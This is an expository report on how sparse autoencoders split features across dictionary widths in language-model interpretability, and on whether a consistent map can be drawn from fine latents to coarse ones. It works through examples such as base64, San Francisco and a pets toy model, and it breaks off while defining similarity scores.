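# Coarse and Fine Features in Neural Network Interpretability: Feature Splitting and the Maps Between Levels

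## Features, dictionaries and granularity

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network between its input and its output. Most of the work discussed here concerns language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network's state at one token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. Later layers compute on these numbers, but the numbers have no human-readable labels.

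A single neuron, one entry in the list of activations, often has no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have largely switched to studying features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the current token being a digit, whether or not any tool has found it.

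That definition is loose, and attempts to tighten it have had limited success. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidates and worked with the third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also doesn't settle how specific a feature should be, since "animal", "dog" and "spaniel" could each have a neuron in a large enough network.

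### Activations as sums of directions

To find features in an activation vector one needs some idea of how they are stored there. The usual assumption is the linear representation hypothesis: each feature has a fixed direction in the space of activations, and the vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. In symbols,

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

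where x is the activation vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. If this holds, adding more of dᵢ to the vector should push the network's behaviour towards feature i. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text. Only the last step, from strengths to vector, has to be linear.

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version (all features are directions) and a weak one (some are). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong version, including days of the week and months of the year, which several language models arrange in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and the result can depend on which property researchers test. In a network trained on records of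 the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Classifiers trained instead to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99% accuracy at one of the middle layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

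### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions can contain at most n mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent far more than n features by using directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, a readout along an overlapping direction also picks up some of its signal.

Elhage and colleagues used small networks to show when storing more features is worth the interference it causes. They trained the networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

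Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an even smaller case by hand. Two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂, which is positive when only the first is present and negative when only the second is. The readout is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0. If each occurs independently with probability p, this readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout explains at most half, so the scheme needs both rare features and a nonlinear step (here, cutting off values below zero). High-dimensional spaces have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

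Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. It should produce polysemantic neurons, but these can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. A neuron that fires for one feature gives a prediction loss of about 0.8, whereas one that fires for two gives about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

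### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

If both hypotheses hold well enough, an interpreter has to find the directions and strengths behind many activation vectors, knowing neither in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns both at once by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions.

The first step is the encoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

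Each row of the matrix W_enc is a pattern to look for. The encoder multiplies that row with x, adds a bias, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. This gives one number zᵢ for each learned unit, or latent, and most of these numbers should be zero. The second step is the decoder:

x̂ = W z + b

Column i of W is the direction of latent i, and the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder scales each active latent's direction by zᵢ, then adds the results and a bias to produce an approximation x̂ of the original vector.

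Training adjusts the two matrices and two biases to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds λ for each unit of activity. The language model stays fixed during training. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The training did not use what the model did afterwards with those activations, so these downstream effects could serve as an independent check on what the SAEs had learned.

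Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show why the penalty is needed. (Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to illustrate superposition.) Let x be twice the first direction. An encoder whose rows are the three directions, with no biases, computes 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns that into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns x exactly. But the three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 3, 1 and 1 or 4, 2 and 2 would also rebuild x. The reconstruction error is zero for all three sets of strengths, but the penalty is lowest for the first, whose total is 2 rather than 5 or 8.

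Making every zᵢ small and every column of W long would lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity, so the columns are normally held to length one. The penalty also pulls strengths below their true values. In the same example, lowering the first strength from 2 to 2 − s adds s² to the error and subtracts λs from the penalty, so the minimum lies at s = λ/2. Penalizing the number of active latents instead would avoid this, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for gradient descent.

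A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each input, setting the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents without shrinking their values. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so one input may use more latents than another. In JumpReLU SAEs, which make up the public collection described in *Gemma Scope* (2024), each latent has its own threshold and outputs zero below it.

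### Width and sparsity

The person training an SAE makes two main choices about the form of its description, width and sparsity. Width is the number of latents in the dictionary, which determines how many distinct directions are available across the data. Sparsity is how few latents are active on one input, and it determines how many of those directions are used to describe a single vector. It is set by λ or by k. For example, a dictionary of 100,000 latents with k = 30 describes each vector using at most 30 of its 100,000 directions.

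Neither number is a measurement of the network. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512-neuron layer, and all of them returned latents. Shi and colleagues stress that the width is a setting, separate from the unknown number of features, and cite a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million of 34 million latents ever became active. For the same reason, this report calls the learned units "latents". Much of the literature, including Bricken and colleagues, calls them "features", which assumes what an SAE is supposed to establish.

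### Direction and firing pattern

A latent has a direction, which is the decoder column it adds to the reconstruction when active, and a firing pattern, which is the set of inputs that activate it and how strongly each one does. The encoder produces the firing pattern, and the encoder row need not match the decoder column. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between the two (1 would mean the same direction, 0 perpendicular ones). If all features were perpendicular, the best encoder row for detecting a feature would be the feature's own direction. When feature directions are close together, the encoder row has to point partly away from neighbouring features to avoid responding to them. Consistent with this, the paper finds that encoder and decoder match more closely for latents that resemble no others.

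Two latents, or a latent and a feature, can match in direction but not in when they activate, or the reverse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents whose decoder columns align with a known feature but which almost never fire for it, because TopK keeps selecting another latent instead. A comparison of directions alone would count that feature as found.

The opposite case appears in Bricken and colleagues' comparison of dictionaries from two separately trained models. Directions in different models are not directly comparable, so the team compared how each latent's direction shifts its model's scores for possible next tokens. In one pair, both latents fire on abbreviated journal names in citations. Their firing patterns correlated at 0.98, but their output effects correlated negatively. Both latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and the negative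 correlation came from small effects on unlikely tokens. When the team weighted the effects by the tokens that actually followed, similarity in firing and similarity in output effects agreed well across the dictionaries. The unweighted comparison was reasonable, but the team would have missed an obvious match if they had relied on it alone.

Researchers compare latents from dictionaries trained on the same network in different ways. Bricken and colleagues compare firing patterns. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares directions, which takes less compute and captures a latent's effect on the reconstruction. Often the choice makes no difference. For example, that paper shows two latents from dictionaries of different widths whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and which fire strongly on the same inputs. The choice matters more when one latent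 is broad and the other narrow, because the narrow latent can point in almost the same direction as the broad one but fire on only a small fraction of its inputs. Their directions then suggest that they are the same feature, while their firing patterns suggest that the narrow one is part of the broad one. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) also compares latents by their effects on the model's output and by descriptions in words, and warns that all of these methods can disagree.

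Firing patterns are hard to compare because latents also fire weakly on tokens that seem unrelated to what they represent. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' latents responds to Arabic script, but only 25% of the tokens are Arabic where it is barely active, compared with 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Any claim that one latent fires only where another does therefore depends on how much weak activity one ignores.

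### Coarse and fine

A coarse latent fires on a broad class of inputs, and a fine latent fires on a narrower one. The journal latent above is very fine, firing on about 0.02% of tokens. A latent for citations in general would be coarser.

Coarse and fine latents, as the terms apply here, come from dictionaries trained on the same activations at the same layer, and they are rival or complementary descriptions of the same vectors. Granularity is therefore unrelated to layer depth. In image networks, early layers tend to detect edges and deeper layers more complex patterns, but those layers are successive stages of one computation. A wide dictionary is not fine throughout, since it can keep some latents almost unchanged from a narrower one.

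One latent can be narrower than another without being its child. A latent for Arabic script is narrower than one for citations, but Arabic script is not a kind of citation. A parent must be present whenever its child is, and feature splitting suggests this relation. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits), and their next larger dictionary had three. It is natural to map each of the three back to the one. If every latent in the fine dictionary had such a parent in the coarse one, the fine dictionary would be a refinement of the coarse one, and a projection would take each fine latent to its parent.

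The same experiments give some reason to doubt that when a broad latent splits into several, each new latent can be mapped back to it without contradiction. Bricken and colleagues found that latents both split and merge from one width to the next, a structure "more complex than a tree", so a fine latent may correspond to two coarse ones. Matching latents by direction may also give a different map from matching them by firing pattern, and mapping a fine latent through a dictionary of intermediate width may lead to a different coarse latent than mapping it directly.

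## How feature splitting was found

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described feature splitting in October 2023. They had trained dictionaries on the same one-layer model, keeping the L1 penalty fixed and changing only the width. Two of the results looked like bugs, but the team came to see both as effects of splitting. The narrowest dictionary, with 512 latents, contained many latents that each fired on every occurrence of one token. The next, with 4,096, contained several latents for what seemed to be a single kind of text, and the one with 16,384 contained many more of these near-duplicates.

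### Three latents for base64

*Towards Monosemanticity* examines feature splitting most closely in base64 text. The single base64 latent in the 512-latent dictionary seems to fire on every base64 token, and the three base64 latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary together cover roughly the same tokens. One of the three fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. These two promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent promotes further digits much less.

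The reason is probably the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits, so "Bq89mp" becomes Bq, 89, mp. A lone digit is therefore never followed by another digit, even in random base64, so a latent for lone digits helps predict what comes next.

The remaining latent had no obvious rule, but it responded particularly strongly to the token ICAgICAg. Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters, and three spaces become ICAg, so this token stands for six spaces. That suggested the latent was for base64 strings that encode ASCII text. The team checked this only on the strings that most strongly activated each of the three latents, looking for stretches that decode into printable characters. The top examples for this latent contained such stretches, and none of the top examples for the other two did.

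The descriptions of the three base64 latents overlap. Two concern whether the current token is a letter or a digit, and the third concerns whether the surrounding string encodes text, so a letter in a string that encodes text fits two of them. The latents' decoder directions are also close together, while their encoder rows are separated by larger angles.

The single-token latents also turned out to be coarse features that split in wider dictionaries. One of them fires on every "P" that begins a word. This is an odd feature for the layer to represent, because the model could learn what usually follows P without using the layer. The team found many latents for P in wider dictionaries, each firing in a different context and affecting the next-token prediction differently. They concluded that the 512-latent dictionary had too few latents to represent these separately.

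### Linking latents across widths

Bricken and colleagues traced splitting through a whole subject area by drawing a graph of latents for mathematics and physics, starting from three latents in the narrowest dictionary that fire on technical writing. They linked two latents if their masked cosine similarity exceeded about 0.4. To calculate this, they took the cosine similarity of the two latents' firing strengths over only the tokens on which the first fires, then over only those on which the second fires, and kept the larger value.

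Suppose a coarse latent fires on 100 tokens and a fine latent fires on 10 of the same tokens, both always with strength 1. Over all tokens, their cosine similarity is 10/√(100 × 10), or about 0.32, which is too low for a link. With the mask, which keeps only the fine latent's ten tokens, the similarity is 1. The mask therefore picks out pairs in which the fine latent fires only where the coarse one does, even if the coarse one fires on many more tokens.

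The threshold is lenient, though. If both latents fire at constant strength, the similarity over the fine latent's tokens is the square root of the fraction on which the coarse latent also fires. A similarity of 0.4 therefore requires the coarse latent to fire on only 16% of those tokens, whereas a true parent would fire on all of them. So a link is weak evidence that the coarse latent is the fine one's parent. The team chose the threshold to keep the graph readable while still showing some of its richness.

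The finer latents in the graph distinguish between topics and between "the" and "a", which precede slightly different noun phrases. The team also saw latents merge as well as split in the graph, though some of the merges might disappear under a stricter threshold.

The split latents also differ in which words they promote. In the 512-latent dictionary, the latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In the 16,384-latent dictionary, one latent for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Since SAE training does not use the model's predictions, these differences are good evidence that the finer latents capture distinctions that affect the model's output,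 but they don't show whether each latent corresponds to one feature.

### The conjecture of true features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in clusters with similar directions. A narrow dictionary would have too few latents to give each feature its own, so it would return broader latents that together cover roughly the same features.

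The team suspected that features cluster mainly because they have similar effects on the output. For example, a model might have several features for full stops in different contexts. All of them should predict a space followed by a capital letter, so it makes sense for them to produce similar neuron activations. When they plotted the directions from all three dictionaries on one two-dimensional map, the base64 latents formed a tight cluster, as did those for Arabic script and many other contexts.

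If the conjecture were right, choosing the "correct" width would matter less, because each width would show the same features at a different resolution. A small dictionary could summarise a large model. Researchers could use coarse latents to find a category of behaviour and finer ones to study its details, much as the team did with base64. But the conjecture wouldn't by itself give a projection from fine to coarse. Two dictionaries could group the same true features differently, so the features grouped under one fine latent might be split between two coarse ones.

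The team worried that if some features are continuous, no finite list of directions may describe them uniquely, which could be why latents kept splitting. They were also surprised to find over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts in one of the wider dictionaries. It seemed more intuitive for the model to represent "the" and the subject of the text separately, and they acknowledged that the L1 penalty might be joining the two. Still, they thought the joint features were probably real to some extent. Separate features for "the" and for physics could only add their effects, promoting words that follow "the" and words common in physics, while a joint feature could predict the noun phrases of physics more precisely.

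Some earlier experiments had failed to find a natural number of features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes dictionaries for small networks that classify handwritten digits. The latents often corresponded to slightly different ways of drawing a digit. The researchers had hoped for an "elbow", a point beyond which extra latents would reduce the reconstruction error much less, but found none. Low error required either about as many latents as images or many active latents per image. They saw no clear sign that the latents were true features rather than clusters of similar images. Later researchers disputed the conjecture more directly, by breaking latents from wide dictionaries into simpler parts and asking whether splitting would ever end.

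### The rival reading: combinations of features

In February 2024, Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that splitting reflects SAEs more than the model. On this view, the true features are simple, such as "the current token is *the*" and "this is mathematical prose", and the latents in a wide dictionary represent common combinations of them.

Till starts from a layer with three features. The first two are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. An SAE with three latents could use one for each feature, or it could use one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the pair, leaving out the third feature. In the second case, a negative encoder weight on the other feature can keep each single-feature latent inactive when both features are present, so the pair needs one active latent instead of two.

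Whether this lowers the loss depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose the three directions are perpendicular, every feature has strength 1, and the penalty λ is 0.1. Separate latents for the pair have a total strength of 2, whereas a single latent pointing between the two directions has a strength of √2, or about 1.41. After allowing for shrinkage, the single latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 on each input that contains the pair. Leaving out the third feature raises the loss by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The SAE therefore has a lower average loss with the combination if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as the third feature. This condition is easy to meet in language, where some words and topics are thousands of times as common as others.

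A fourth latent would let the SAE represent the rare feature if the first two features always occurred in the same proportion. If the proportion varies, Till argues, the SAE may use the extra latent for another mixture of those two features. In a wider SAE, a latent for "the" in mathematics could be replaced by one for "the" in mathematics and topology and another for "the" in mathematics and abstract algebra. If the underlying features are perpendicular and equally strong, these two latents share two of their three components and have a cosine similarity of 2/3.

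Clusters of similar directions therefore don't favour either account, and neither do the next-token differences by themselves, because adding a direction for topology to one for "the" would also promote topological nouns. Till suggested a better test, which is to check whether the direction for "the" in mathematics is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematics. Till also proposed penalising similar decoder directions during training to see whether reconstruction gets worse. In a quick trial described in the comments under the post, an 8,192-latent dictionary scored 0.828 on reconstruction with such a penalty and 0.846 without it, at nearly the same sparsity. The drop was small, but the score doesn't measure whether the latents became simpler.

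Another comment raises a problem with defining true features in terms of unlimited SAE width. With enough latents, an SAE could assign each possible input its own latent and reconstruct the input perfectly from that latent alone, which would reveal nothing about the structure the inputs share. Till doubted that a one-layer encoder could do this, since latents for nearby inputs would also fire.

### Splitting in a large model

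All of Bricken and colleagues' examples came from a one-layer model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from its middle layer. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. They grouped these latents by closeness of direction and related meaning, so the eleven may also fire where the original did not.

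The largest dictionary also has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its neighbours include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for popular tourist attractions fires on the bridge too. The bridge latent has at least two plausible parents, San Francisco and tourist attractions, and neither is a kind of the other. Merging is more intuitive here than in the mathematics graph because the bridge belongs to both categories.

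Some new latents don't come from splits. The two larger dictionaries contain a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart near San Francisco in the smallest one. Even the largest dictionary has latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model can list them all. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept gets its own latent depends closely on how often it appears in the training data. A wide dictionary can therefore have eleven latents around San Francisco but none for a particular London borough. Till's account predicts this kind of imbalance, but so does the original conjecture if San Francisco's finer features are more common.

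### Splitting without a finer meaning

In these examples, nobody knew in advance what the right latents would be. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a task where more was known about them. The language model GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once. The model relies partly on a binary attribute, which is whether that name comes first or second in the opening clause.

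The researchers averaged activations over prompts with each value to get one direction for "first" and one for "second". Swapping one for the other had much the same effect on the model's predictions as swapping in activations from a real prompt, with over 80% agreement, so two directions were enough to control the attribute. SAEs trained on the same task still split it into ten or more latents in one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with the same value. These sets mostly didn't overlap, and none had a clear meaning. The SAEs could have used those latents for the repeated names, which the head also represents, but they found few of the names.

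Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the binary attribute may not be part of the best sparse description of the model's state. They also tested whether the SAEs were merely overfitting. SAEs trained from different random starting points, or on different sets of prompts, produced latents for the attribute that were more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting was probably not the whole explanation.

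They then reproduced the effect with artificial activations drawn from two round clouds of random points. A suitable randomly initialised SAE with enough latents achieved a lower loss than an ideal one with one latent per cloud. Such SAEs exist for any strength of the L1 penalty, even with unlimited data. The clouds contain neither finer features nor combinations of features, so an SAE can split a latent even when both accounts of splitting imply that it should not.

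## What a consistent map from fine to coarse requires

Whatever causes a latent to split, we can ask how the new latents relate to the one they replaced. Mathematics has two standard notions of one description being finer than another. One allows the units of a description to overlap and the other does not, which determines whether there is a unique map from fine to coarse.

### Partitions

A partition divides a set into non-empty cells, with every member of the set in exactly one cell. In *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving*, Jakovac and Telcs (2026) define one partition as a refinement of another if every fine cell lies inside a coarse cell. Their example is dog breeds, which refine the class of dogs. Because coarse cells don't overlap, each fine cell lies inside only one of them. This gives exactly one projection, which sends each fine cell to the coarse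 cell that contains it.

Projections between partitions also compose, meaning that going from fine to coarse through a middle level gives the same result as going directly. If terriers lie inside dogs and dogs lie inside mammals, then terriers lie inside mammals and inside no other cell of the coarsest partition.

Two partitions of the same set need not be ordered in this way. If one partition sorts pets by species and another sorts them by age, neither refines the other. Jakovac and Telcs define the common refinement of two partitions by intersecting their cells, which here gives puppies, adult dogs, kittens and adult cats. Each of these four cells maps to one species and one age group.

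### Overlapping covers

A dictionary can contain both groupings. If it has latents for dogs, cats, young animals and adult animals, every puppy activates two of them. In real SAEs, one token often activates dozens of latents. The sets of inputs that activate each latent therefore form a cover rather than a partition. A cover of a set is a collection of subsets that together include all of it and may overlap.

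Curry (2014), in *Sheaves, Cosheaves and Applications*, defines refinement for covers almost as for partitions, by requiring every fine set to lie inside some coarse set. But in a cover, a fine set may lie inside several coarse sets. To get a map, one has to pick a single coarse set for each fine set, and Curry notes that the result "depends on which inclusions were chosen". For example, if Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent fires only where both the San Francisco and tourist attraction latents fire, inclusion gives no reason to prefer either as its parent.

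The choice doesn't matter for some purposes. Curry considers data attached to every open set of a space, with maps between the data of larger and smaller sets that give the same result along every route. If a fine set lies inside both A and B, it also lies inside their overlap, so the maps for both choices can pass through the overlap's data. Curry uses this to prove that the choice doesn't affect the combined data of the whole cover. Dictionaries generally lack this structure. The San Francisco and tourist attraction latents each have a direction, but the dictionary may have no latent for San Francisco's tourist attractions to connect them.

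Separately chosen maps may also fail to compose. Suppose a medium dictionary has a latent for San Francisco's roads and bridges, which lies inside San Francisco but not inside tourist attractions. The bridge latent then maps to San Francisco through the medium dictionary, but a direct map could send it to tourist attractions. To avoid this, one can choose only the maps between neighbouring widths and define the longer map as their composite. This works because inclusion is transitive, but it requires each dictionary to refine the next smaller one.

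Refinement of covers can also hold without being informative. As Curry points out, every cover refines the trivial cover, whose only member is the whole space. Similarly, a coarse dictionary with one latent that fires on everything would give every fine latent a parent.

### Splitting as a union of firing patterns

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define feature splitting in terms of sets. Let θ be the set of inputs on which a coarse latent fires, and θ₁, …, θᵣ the sets for the finer latents that replace it. The coarse latent has split if

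θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, with θᵢ ∩ θⱼ ≈ ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

The sets of inputs that activate the fine latents together cover roughly the same inputs as the coarse latent's set, and they barely overlap. Zhang and colleagues expect little overlap because an input in more than one fine set would activate several latents, making its representation less sparse.

This makes each split look like a partition of one coarse latent, but the definition doesn't constrain the other coarse latents, so the same θ₁ could also be part of a split of another one. The definition also ignores directions and strengths, and it doesn't require the fine sets to mean anything. Makelov and colleagues found meaningless latents for the order of two names, each firing on its own small group of prompts, and these would probably satisfy the definition.

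Nested meanings also don't guarantee nested firing patterns. Zhang and colleagues tested this within single dictionaries, using 36 SAEs for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B and tokens labelled by their first letters. These labels are exactly nested, since every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s". For each prefix, they considered the latents that fire on at least 70% of its tokens and picked the one with the smallest firing set. The longer prefix's latent had a firing set strictly inside that of the shorter prefix's latent in only 0.8% of 58,104 nested prefix pairs. In 39% of pairs, both prefixes had the same latent, as with "w" and "wa", and in 29% the two firing sets were not nested.

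Part of the reason is that latents for a letter tend to respond to it anywhere near the start of a token. Tokens beginning with "tw" therefore activate the latents for both "t" and "w", and the rule picks "w" because its latent fires on fewer tokens. This is another example of the ambiguity of covers, but here each token has only one correct label.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for parents without using labels. They paired each latent with the narrowest latent that fires on at least 70% of its tokens. When this parent fired on under 1% of all tokens, it represented a broader category that included the child's concept in 70% of cases, as when latents for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. But for 87% of the children, the parent fired on at least 1% of all tokens. Many latents therefore have a parent that covers most of their tokens, but it is usually too broad to be informative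 about them.

### Four conditions

There is no agreed standard for a consistent map from fine to coarse latents. The four conditions below are an assembly for clarity, and most papers check only one or two of them:

1. Each fine latent has one coarse image.
2. The firing pattern of a coarse latent can be recovered from those of the fine latents that map to it.
3. Its direction can be recovered from theirs.
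4. The maps compose, so that going from a large dictionary to a medium one and then to a small one gives the same result as going from large to small.

There are two ways to handle a fine latent with several possible images. One is to add a rule that picks one of them, such as the smallest containing latent. The other is to divide the fine latent among its candidates. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* does this by weighting each latent by its average squared activation and computing the optimal transport of one dictionary's weight onto another's. Each latent then gets shares that sum to one. Shares can describe a bridge latent that belongs partly to San Francisco and partly to tourist attractions, but the resulting map is no longer a projection.

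Recovering a firing pattern requires comparing the coarse latent with its fine latents as a group. The same paper analyses an ideal split, in which each fine latent matches the coarse latent's activation on its own portion of the inputs and is zero elsewhere. The fine activations then add up exactly to the coarse one. But the cosine similarity between the firing patterns of the coarse latent and a single fine latent is only the square root of the fine latent's share of the coarse latent's total squared activation. If four fine latents have equal shares, each has a similarity of 0.5.

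In this ideal split all the latents have the same direction, so the coarse direction is trivial to recover. In general, recovering a feature's direction is independent of recovering the inputs on which it is active. The paper proves that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and identical firing patterns, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every activation vector exactly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) similarly uses separate tests for the two kinds of recovery.

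Recovering a coarse latent's direction as a weighted sum of fine directions is too easy if the weights can be anything, because n linearly independent directions in an n-dimensional space can be combined to give any vector. The condition is stricter if the weights come from the data, for example from each fine latent's average activation on the inputs that activate the coarse latent.

Composition is harder when matches are approximate. Suppose two latents match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That allows an angle of about 45.6 degrees between them, so two matches in a row allow about 91 degrees, and the first and last latents may be perpendicular. Approximate inclusion has the same problem. Suppose a fine latent fires on ten tokens, a medium latent fires on nine of those and on 1,000 tokens in total, and a coarse latent fires on 900 of the 1,000. Both inclusions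 are 90% complete, but the nine tokens could all be among the 100 that the coarse latent misses.

### Pets, dogs and cats

A small example shows how the conditions can come apart. Suppose a model represents every dog as the vector (1, 0.5, 0) and every cat as (1, 0, 0.5), and that dogs and cats are equally common. The first coordinate stands for being a pet, the second for being a dog and the third for being a cat. There are three dictionaries, none of which uses biases in the decoder:

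- The small dictionary has one latent, along (1, 0.25, 0.25), which fires on both animals. This is the best single direction for reconstructing them.
- The medium dictionary has two latents, one along each type of input. They can be called pet-dog and pet-cat.
- The large dictionary has three latents along the axes: pet, which fires on both animals, and dog and cat, which fire on one each.

The example follows Peng and colleagues, who describe a parent feature that disappears at medium width and returns at a larger one. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, they found cases where recovery of a parent fell and then rose again as the dictionary grew.

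Training on these two inputs alone would not favour the large dictionary. The medium and large dictionaries both reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but an L1 penalty favours latents for combinations, as in Till's argument, because the total strength per input is about 1.12 in the medium dictionary and 1.5 in the large one. More generally, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that an optimal dictionary under this penalty never contains a latent that fires only when another one does. Separate latents become more useful when the same features also occur in other combinations, and when a fixed limit on active latents replaces the penalty.

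The medium dictionary maps consistently onto the small one. Its two latents fire only on inputs where the small latent fires, and at least one of them fires on every such input. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the small latent, and their average points in exactly the same direction as the small latent.

The large dictionary also projects onto the small one, since pet, dog and cat all fire only on inputs that activate the small latent. Weighting their axes by their average strengths of 1, 0.25 and 0.25 gives the small latent's direction, (1, 0.25, 0.25). This is not a split in Zhang and colleagues' sense, though, because pet overlaps with both dog and cat. Without pet, dog and cat satisfy the definition perfectly, as they don't overlap and together they cover the inputs that activate the small latent. But an equal mixture of their directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with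 the small latent, so dog and cat alone recover its firing pattern but not its direction.

The difficulty lies between large and medium:

| Large latent | Fires on | Medium latent that contains it | Cosine with pet-dog | Cosine with pet-cat | Cosine with small latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | dogs and cats | none | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| dog | dogs | pet-dog | 0.45 | 0 | 0.24 |
| cat | cats | pet-cat | 0 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

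If each latent in the large dictionary must map to a medium latent that fires whenever it does, then dog maps to pet-dog and cat maps to pet-cat, but pet has no image because it fires on more inputs than either medium latent. The large dictionary is therefore not a refinement of the medium one, although both are refinements of the small one, so the three don't form a chain. Whether the maps compose can't be checked for pet, because it has no route through the medium dictionary.

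Inclusion works better in the opposite direction. Pet-dog fires only where both pet and dog fire, so the medium dictionary refines the large one, and each medium latent has two possible images. The small and large dictionaries refine each other, since the small latent and pet fire on the same inputs, whereas two different partitions can never refine each other. A wider dictionary therefore does not necessarily refine a narrower one.

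Matching by direction gives nearly the reverse result. With a cosine threshold of 0.7, pet has two counterparts in the medium dictionary, while dog and cat have none. Someone using this threshold would conclude that dog and cat are new in the large dictionary, although the medium dictionary has latents that fire on exactly the same inputs. Because pet's two cosines are equal, any threshold matches it to both medium latents or to neither.

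The result also depends on how strongly the model represents each feature. If the second and third features had a strength of 1.1 instead of 0.5, dog and cat would each match one medium latent at the same threshold, with a cosine of 0.74, and pet would match neither, at 0.67. The firing patterns would not change. Whether two latents pass a cosine threshold therefore depends on how much the shared and specific features each contribute to the medium latent's direction, as well as on whether the two latents correspond.

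Dividing pet between the two medium latents fixes much of this. Applying the method of *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* to the example, with costs set from firing patterns and no smoothing term, sends half of pet's weight to pet-dog and half to pet-cat. All of dog's weight goes to pet-dog, and all of cat's goes to pet-cat. On dog inputs, pet contributes (1, 0, 0) and dog contributes (0, 0.5, 0), which together give pet-dog's direction exactly. The shares also compose, since both halves of pet end up at the small latent, but this is to be expected when the small dictionary has only one latent. With several, the shares obtained through the medium dictionary could differ from those computed directly.

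## Measuring which features correspond

Researchers map one dictionary onto another by scoring pairs of latents for similarity and then applying a rule that turns the scores into links. Changing either the score or the rule can change the map.

### Three scores for a pair of latents

The cheapest score is the cosine similarity of the two directions:

cos(i, j) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

It needs only the decoder matrices and no text, so it ignores when the latents fire. The Pearson correlation of their strengths does the reverse:

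r(i, j) = cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) / (σᵢ σⱼ)

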